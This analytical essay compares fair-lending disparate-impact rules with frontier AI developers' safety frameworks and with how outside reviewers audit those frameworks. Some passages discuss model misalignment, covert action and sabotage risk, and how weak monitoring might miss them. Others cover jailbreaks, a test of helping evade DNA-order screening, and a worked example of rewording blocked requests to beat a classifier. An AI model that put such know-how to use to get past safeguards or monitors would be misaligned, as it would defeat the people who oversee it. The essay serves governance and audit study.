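The administration's argument rests on the effects of disparate-impact liability as well as the wording of the statutes. Executive Order 14281 says that this liability "all but requires" companies to consider race and engage in racial balancing. According to the Department of Justice, a company cannot know its legal risk until it has sorted people by race and compared the results. If it finds a gap, it can defend the practice in an expensive lawsuit with an uncertain outcome, or it can adjust the practice until the gap disappears. A cautious company will often adjust even a justified practice, and will end up treating people differently because of their race.

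The threat of a lawsuit can push organizations toward decisions based on race. New Haven, for example, threw out valid firefighter exam results to avoid being sued. The mortgage bankers argue that lenders are also being pushed toward decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. They point to a line in New Jersey's rule under which an interest in "achieving diversity" can itself justify a challenged practice.

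The order exaggerates when it says the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Showing unequal outcomes is only the first step of the test. A company can also reduce a gap in outcomes by choosing between equally accurate models, although the Office of Legal Counsel's view would make even that risky.

Civil rights groups argue that banning only intentional discrimination is nearly useless against algorithms. A model trained to predict default has no motive, its developer may have wanted only accurate predictions, and a rejected applicant sees only the refusal. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that such models can "bake in" earlier discrimination from their training data. For example, a model might penalize borrowers who have used high-cost lenders, although some did so because banks avoided their neighborhoods.

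Even knowing that a decision will harm a group may not be enough to prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker must have acted "because of" the harm, not merely "in spite of" it. By that standard, the New Jersey lender could know that its model rejected more Black applicants than necessary and still lack discriminatory intent. In the Workday case, the court allowed only the claims about effects to proceed.

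The administration replies that plaintiffs can still use statistics as evidence of intent. Statistics help when a company's records also suggest a motive, but they help less when software found the pattern by itself. The administration's legal case is strong for Title VI, which the Supreme Court has said covers only intentional discrimination, but weak for Title VII, because Congress wrote the effects test into that law. The civil rights groups have the better argument on whether intent rules can catch biased algorithms in practice.

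### Notice, reasons and review

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final decision. A court can then set the rule aside if it conflicts with the statute or if the agency's reasoning was inadequate.

The CFPB followed the basic steps. It proposed its rule in November 2025 and allowed 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving. A coalition of 21 attorneys general objected, according to Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB's amendments to Regulation B* (2025). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Lenders and auditors then had three months to prepare. The bureau was entitled to adopt a rule that most commenters opposed, but it had to respond to significant objections, and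 the plaintiffs now argue that it dismissed many of them without a reasoned explanation. Few outsiders could bring a similar lawsuit against a frontier developer that revised a capability threshold without good reasons.

The Justice Department skipped the comment period by using an exception for rules about grants, loans and contracts. It published detailed reasons, but funding recipients and the people they serve learned of the final rule on the day it took effect.

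Judicial review has been slow. The plaintiffs in the first CFPB case did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027, almost six months after the rule took effect. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders can follow the new rule unless a court intervenes.

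These procedures protect the text of a regulation better than its enforcement. An agency can stop bringing disparate impact cases without first inviting comments, and courts rarely review a decision not to enforce. Demand for audits can fall just as quickly. Two of the plaintiffs in the first case, BLDS and SolasAI, test lending models for discrimination and say they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back in response to the rule.

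## Capability thresholds and how developers set, test and revise them

Unlike a lender, which can't change Regulation B, a frontier developer can rewrite the safety framework that its auditors apply. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three have since revised their frameworks.

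### From a threat to a decision

A safety framework links a feared event to a decision about a particular model. For known biological weapons, the chain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has six links:

1. Threat scenario: someone with an undergraduate science degree makes or obtains a biological weapon and uses it, with catastrophic results.
2. Capability: a model supplies the technical help that this person lacks.
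3. Threshold: the model can "significantly help" such people.
4. Tests: nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the company uses safer stand-ins, such as planning a difficult but harmless biology project.
5. Safeguards: Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), vets users who need exemptions, pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and protects the model against theft.
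6. Decision: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model.

New York City gives its bias auditors a formula. Here the developer makes every choice in the chain, including how to test.

The tests vary widely. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, probing by experts, long virology tasks, knowledge questions, and a test of whether the model could help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. None of these tests measures the threshold itself. A model that answers virology questions well may be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, and one that scores badly may do better with tools the testers didn't give it.

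Because the tests are indirect, the burden of proof matters. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold then in force, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities, the higher of its two levels, in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold. Under the current policy, the company discusses whether it believes a model has crossed one. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the two policies can lead to different conclusions.

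### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. Anthropic calls its two levels CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it rewrote in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has one level covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

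| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, catastrophic weapons. | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| Higher threshold | The model can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people. | None |
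| What the company promises | Keep safeguards at least as strong as today's, and extend them to more uses at the higher level. | Do not release the model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the higher level, this also applies during development. | Before release, review the case that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

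Anthropic defines its higher threshold, CB-2, in the most detail. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programs. This team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design, test and spread a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist.

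"Normally" here means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from comparing each model only with the one before it and concluding every time that the new model adds little.

The lower thresholds are vaguer. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon, or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. Google DeepMind's level refers to expected harm, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage, so an evaluator needs to estimate how likely people are to attempt an attack as well as what the model can do.

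Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-2, it recommends that every developer have safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. This would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans only to extend safeguards at least as strong as its present ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. An auditor who checks Anthropic against its own plan would therefore apply a lower standard than Anthropic thinks the danger requires.

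### The decisions on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic decided against CB-2 largely by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had placed below CB-2 three weeks earlier "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. If the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one about Opus 5.5 probably is too.

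In November, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of the main exercise. Teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths. Some results suggested a very capable model:

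- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the phage scenario, 13 of 16 participants considered the task impossible to finish in 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 did.

Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, 7.5 times the 16 hours that participants had in mind. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 also cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

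Those weaknesses seem to have outweighed the time saved. The threshold concerns replacing a rare specialist, and much of what a specialist adds is knowing which ideas will work. But the teams also had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the low feasibility scores might understate what the model could do in a better setup.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached CB-2 and thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions of this kind, but objects to the method. Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement, without specifying what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz expects that some model will eventually overcome the present weaknesses in one step, and doubts that these tests would detect this in advance.

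Gradual improvement is also hard to detect by comparing each model with the one before. If each of ten models were 10% better than its predecessor, the last would be about 2.6 times as good as the original model, but no single comparison would look alarming. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline should guard against this, but only if evaluators compare new models with it. The summary of the Opus 5.5 decision compares that model with Mythos 5.1.

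The decision on Opus 5.5 had less practical effect than it might seem, because Anthropic released the model with expanded biological safeguards anyway. Safeguards can also change while the threshold stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which hand some biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut such handovers by about 85% in its tests and let the model help with a wider range of biology. The company described the change as a large reduction in false alarms. An auditor would also want to know whether the narrower safeguards missed dangerous requests more often.

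### Why a phrase leaves more discretion than a ratio

Auditors with the same hiring records will agree on the impact ratio and whether it is below 0.8, even if they disagree about what that means for the employer. A capability threshold that uses the phrase "significantly help" specifies no quantity to calculate and no level to compare it with.

Suppose a company asks two groups of volunteers to plan a biology project, one with its model and one without. The group with the model gets 60% of the steps right, and the other gets 25%. One evaluator divides the scores and reports that the model made people 2.4 times as successful. Another notes that even the plans made with the model got 40% of the steps wrong and would have failed. Both describe the data correctly, yet they could defend different conclusions about whether the model crossed the threshold.

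A significance test would not settle whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, because with enough volunteers even a gain too small to help an attacker would be statistically significant. In the IAASB's terms, the threshold is not a very reliable criterion, because competent evaluators can reach different results from the same evidence.

When Anthropic dropped its preset evaluations in October 2024, it argued that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. An impact ratio doesn't have this problem, because the meaning of a selection rate stays the same when a new model comes out.

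A numerical threshold is useful only if people can measure the quantity it refers to. A model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if AI progress runs at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, so their combined effect grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

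The company has to estimate how fast the field would be moving without AI, because nobody can observe it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold, and points to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. METR's estimate and the threshold may not measure the same thing, since faster research inside one company need not double the overall pace of progress.

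### Who approves a change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects board members. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and helps decide whether a model meets it.

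Anthropic's public log (2026) dates the May 2025 and February 2026 changes to the day they took effect. The company's policy includes no comment period for outsiders. The CFPB, by contrast, took public comments on its lending rule and gave lenders three months to prepare.

The changes have gone in both directions:

| Date | Main change in Anthropic's policy | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
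| October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a general case for safety, doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, and added a threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs, but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard | Looser |
| February 2026 | Replaced the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added regular risk reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
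| April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Looser |
| July 2026 | Clarified that the research threshold does not cover steady or slowing overall progress | Looser |

### The security standard of May 2025

ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the safeguards a model needed once it reached the lower biological threshold, including security against theft of the model. Before May 14, 2025, the only attackers this security standard did not have to stop were highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On that day, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

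Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. An auditor checking the company's security on May 13 would have had to assess whether a skilled employee could steal the model, but the standard no longer required this by the time of the release.

Anthropic argued that such insiders hardly affected the risk. Its biological threat scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) than through theft. Anthropic also said that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable for beginners making known weapons, but Anthropic could have made it long before the release, and it was free to decide for itself whether the argument was good enough.

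### The February 2026 rewrite

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could normally deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

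The rewrite removed the general commitment to have adequate safeguards in place first. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving systems that could automate AI research:

- Anthropic is ahead: it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
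- Competitors are careful: it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until it matches their overall level of protection.

If even one competitor with such a model is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. An April 2026 revision made explicit that the policy still lets the company pause whenever it wants.

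Anthropic has new duties if it goes ahead mainly because its own contribution to the risk is small compared with everyone else's. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, and the company must describe its competitors' safeguards and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outside reviewers now examine some of these risk reports.

### The new-weapons threshold of May 2026

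Anthropic's earlier threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help threat actors. On May 26, 2026, the company changed the test to whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz calls this a weakening because a model can now help in many other ways without reaching the threshold. The new wording rests on the assumption that rare expertise is the only obstacle that matters. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card for Opus 4.8 but a revision in the policy itself.

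A simplified example shows why the wording matters. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a team has a 20% chance of completing each one. Its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. A model that doubles the chance of success at three of the stages raises this to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 1.28%. Most people would call an eightfold increase significant help, yet the model may not have replaced a single world-leading specialist. But if the fourth stage were impossible without such a specialist, the model would not have helped at all. Anthropic's new threshold makes sense only if the real obstacle is closer to this need for a specialist.

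When Anthropic assessed its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, it found the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It believed that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but it still placed the model below the threshold. Under the threshold's earlier wording, that belief would have been a strong reason to decide that the model had crossed it.

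### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause much like the footnote in Anthropic's old policy. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first confirm that the level of risk in the world had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

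The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decisions. Outsiders learned of the clause when OpenAI published the new version. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment should make any use of the clause visible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's system was dangerous enough to justify an adjustment and whether its own safeguards remained stronger.

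An auditor has to treat such a clause as part of the criterion. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard and met all the clause's conditions, a compliance review would find nothing wrong, even though people using the model would have less protection than before.

### Better knowledge or moving limits

Developers defend many of these revisions by noting that the early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and that the level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards.

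The first policy also called for a sixfold safety margin, so that a model could grow considerably between tests without unexpectedly crossing a threshold. Anthropic abandoned that figure, admitting in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin because its methods could not predict it with confidence.

Anthropic also admitted in the same review that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months. The company said that rushing had lowered the quality of the tests. That may be true, but a bank that missed a legal deadline could not extend it on its own authority.

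Critics say that developers change their limits when those limits start to constrain them, and the timing of some changes lends this some support. The security standard became looser eight days before the first model had to meet it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a research threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The threshold for new weapons rose shortly before the arrival of a model that might have met the old one.

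Still, the dates fit either explanation. A company learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, which is also when changing it is most convenient. If companies changed thresholds only because of what they learned, one would expect them to tighten the limits about as often as they loosened them. Since May 2025, the main changes to Anthropic's limits on its models have mostly loosened them, while the stricter changes have concerned reporting and review. This pattern favors the critics' explanation, although seven revisions are too few to prove a motive.

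Anthropic's defence of the February 2026 change does not depend on having learned that a threshold was wrong. The company argues that the danger to society comes from all developers together, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

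Whether the argument works depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer contributes 1 unit of risk and two careless rivals contribute 3 each, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. If its customers and researchers move to the rivals and each rival's contribution rises to 3.6, the total rises to 7.2. Anthropic expects something like the second outcome. But a pause might also persuade regulators to act or make it easier for rivals to stop, and a company that profits from continuing has an incentive to doubt that a pause would have these effects.

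Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it might not honor. But it warns that other developers may use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Even before the rewrite, OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's footnote had made safeguards depend partly on rivals.

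Auditors also have less to check under the rewritten policy. Under the old policy, an auditor could check whether Anthropic had released a model without the required safeguards or an interim equivalent. Under the new one, the company can still pause, but an auditor cannot find it in breach if it does not.

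## Checking compliance with a framework versus judging whether it is adequate

A developer can rewrite its framework, but an outsider can still check whether the developer keeps the promises in the current version. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines how such a review could work. Other outside reviewers have applied their own criteria and reached critical findings.

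### Did the company do what it promised?

Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to make developers more likely to follow their frameworks, and to give people inside and outside the company some assurance that they do. The reviews also cost money, could leak sensitive information, and could hurt the company's reputation if the findings are bad. Homewood and colleagues think methods from other industries can reduce these problems. The risk to reputation also helps make a review credible, because outsiders would have little reason to trust one that could never embarrass the company.

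A company that wants a review has to decide who conducts it, what information they can use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each question, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious, and a comprehensive approach.

How a review is done can change what it finds. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for hacking skills before release. In a small review, a consultant reads the test reports once a year, confirms that there is one for each model, and writes to the board. In a thorough one, the reviewer also interviews the testers, checks the computer logs, and publishes a summary. If the developer tested an early version of a model and released a later one, only the second reviewer is likely to notice.

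In October 2024, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review would not cover substantive outcomes. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy had contained both procedural promises, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, and substantive ones, such as pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A procedural reviewer could confirm that the officer received the test results on time, but would not judge whether the officer then made the right decision.

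The first annual review would have been due in late 2025. As of early December 2026, none appears to be public, though Anthropic may have commissioned one privately. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was yet providing assurance about compliance with safety frameworks. Developers paid for narrower checks, such as tests of particular capabilities and security certifications. The best-known finding of non-compliance, that Anthropic finished tests three days late, came from the company's own review.

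A reviewer also needs to know which document to check compliance against. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the second document has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If a company has two frameworks, a report that it "complied with its framework" means little unless the reviewer names the one they checked.

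### What developers ask outsiders to do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes three ways in which they use outside assessors:

- Confirmation: the assessor reruns the developer's tests, examines whether they measure the right thing, or checks the reasoning that leads from the results to a conclusion about safety.
- Robustness: the assessor tests the developer's conclusions with other methods, such as new ways of getting around the safeguards.
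- Supplementation: the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Confirmation can go further than checking whether the developer followed its procedures. Suppose a developer promised to run a test of biological knowledge and did so. That would satisfy a compliance reviewer, but an assessor doing confirmation work might object that the test measures general microbiology, which many harmless people know, instead of the ability to make a weapon.

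But confirmation still takes place within the developer's framework, and a robustness assessor usually tests a safety claim that the developer has chosen to make. None of the three functions requires the assessor to judge whether a capability threshold is set at the right level. Developers also decide when and how deeply to involve assessors. The forum acknowledges that different assessors' results are difficult to compare without technical standards for these evaluations.

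### Criteria from aviation and nuclear power

Some outsiders have assessed the frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies for the research organization SaferAI. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

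Under that proposal, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of safeguards to match, and explains why those safeguards would keep the risk below the limit. For example, a company might commit to having safeguards that stop 99% of attacks by a skilled team once the company's model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and to pausing if it can't build them.

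Stelling and colleagues turned this into 65 weighted criteria. They published 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | What a company should describe | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How it finds known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
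| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use and how it checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting existing practices, especially in governance, where other industries offer many models. Such a company would still miss the other 46% of the points because no company had made the remaining commitments in full.

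Oversight was especially weak. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Many of the promises would also be hard to check. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A reviewer can't easily show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

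The study records which commitments a company has put on paper, not their quality or whether anyone keeps them, so a low score does not prove that the company is dangerous. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a careless one could score well by copying good language. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. One could also object that aviation's standards grew out of decades of accidents, which frontier developers do not have. Stelling and colleagues answer that some AI accidents could be irreversible, so developers cannot safely learn in the same way. That is a good reason to demand precise plans, but it doesn't show that these 65 criteria have the right weights.

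### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, by contrast, has directly examined the evidence about danger in Anthropic's regular risk reports. The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting in ways their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

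Anthropic supports this rating with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some other kinds of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

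The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so a reviewer who relied on the old models' limited capabilities would have to reassess the risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

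A hypothetical example shows how both judgments can be right. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the developer's tests find nothing. If the tests catch 30% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls only to about 7%. If they catch 95%, it falls to about 0.6%. In both cases the reviewer's best guess is that the model is safe, but only the second set of tests comes close to ruling out dangerous misalignment.

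In this review, Anthropic claimed that the risk was low, and METR used expert judgment to set the standard of proof for that claim. Another competent reviewer might have asked for more or less evidence, and no written standard could have settled the difference.

The reviews have nevertheless influenced what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received on March 3. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion, and it wrote a second review to account for the changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR published both reviews in each case, so readers can compare them.

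METR can also assess the same risk at several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A compliance reviewer would have had to use a different framework at each company, which would have made the results hard to compare.

### Confidence in a finding

Brundage and colleagues would combine these approaches by having auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and measure it against its own policies, regulation and industry best practice. An audit could therefore find that a company had kept its promises but fallen behind its competitors. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors could define their own metrics, so the company would not choose all the tests itself.

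However, industry best practice is a weak criterion when the industry's practices are weak. If auditors had used it in late 2025, a company could have matched the best of its peers on every point and still have scored only 54% on SaferAI's criteria.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think Levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

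An audit can provide high assurance that a developer meets a weak criterion. Suppose a developer promises that its safeguards will block half of all dangerous requests. An auditor with full access to the company's records could be almost certain that the developer keeps this promise, even though half of the dangerous requests would still get through. Another auditor might apply a much stricter standard but reach only a tentative conclusion because they had to rely on the company's own figures.

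A reviewer can also have better grounds for confidence in its conclusions than its readers do. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could judge how much they were taking on trust.

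### Passing one review and failing the other

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a classifier will block at least 90% of requests for help with biological weapons. A compliance reviewer sends the classifier a large set of such requests and finds that it blocks 93%, so the developer passes.

A reviewer judging whether the framework is adequate considers whether an attacker could succeed through repeated attempts. The framework does not require the developer to suspend people who make dangerous requests, so an attacker can reword a blocked request and send it again. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. The developer has complied with the framework, but the framework does little to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

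A second developer has a stricter framework. Its classifier must block 99.9% of dangerous requests, and the developer must suspend any account after three blocked requests and check customers' identities so that they can't open new accounts. An attacker has about a 0.3% chance of success. The framework also requires the safety officer to sign the test results before a model's release, and the officer signs two days late. This developer passes the adequacy review but fails the compliance review, even though the late signature causes no harm.

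The breach could have been much worse. If engineers had forgotten to switch on the classifier for one group of customers, anyone in that group could have got help on the first attempt. The two verdicts would have been the same, because the framework would still be adequate and the developer would still have broken it. A compliance report therefore needs to describe what each breach led to, as well as count the breaches, because an adequate framework only reduces risk if the company follows it.

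Real cases are less clear-cut. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, as it had promised, and METR found the evidence in one section insufficient. This resembles the first developer's position, although METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with the rest of its policy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to judging adequacy than to checking compliance. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, Anthropic misapplied its own criterion while the risk was still low. Low risk in July also doesn't show that the framework would keep risk low later.

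### Where to start

The best argument for starting with compliance is that reviewers can check it now. They do not have to settle how much risk is acceptable, and the company can hardly object to a standard that it wrote. Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal auditors, note that methods for auditing governance are well established and relatively cheap. The findings of governance audits also stay current longer than tests of a model's safeguards, which go out of date as people discover new ways around the safeguards.

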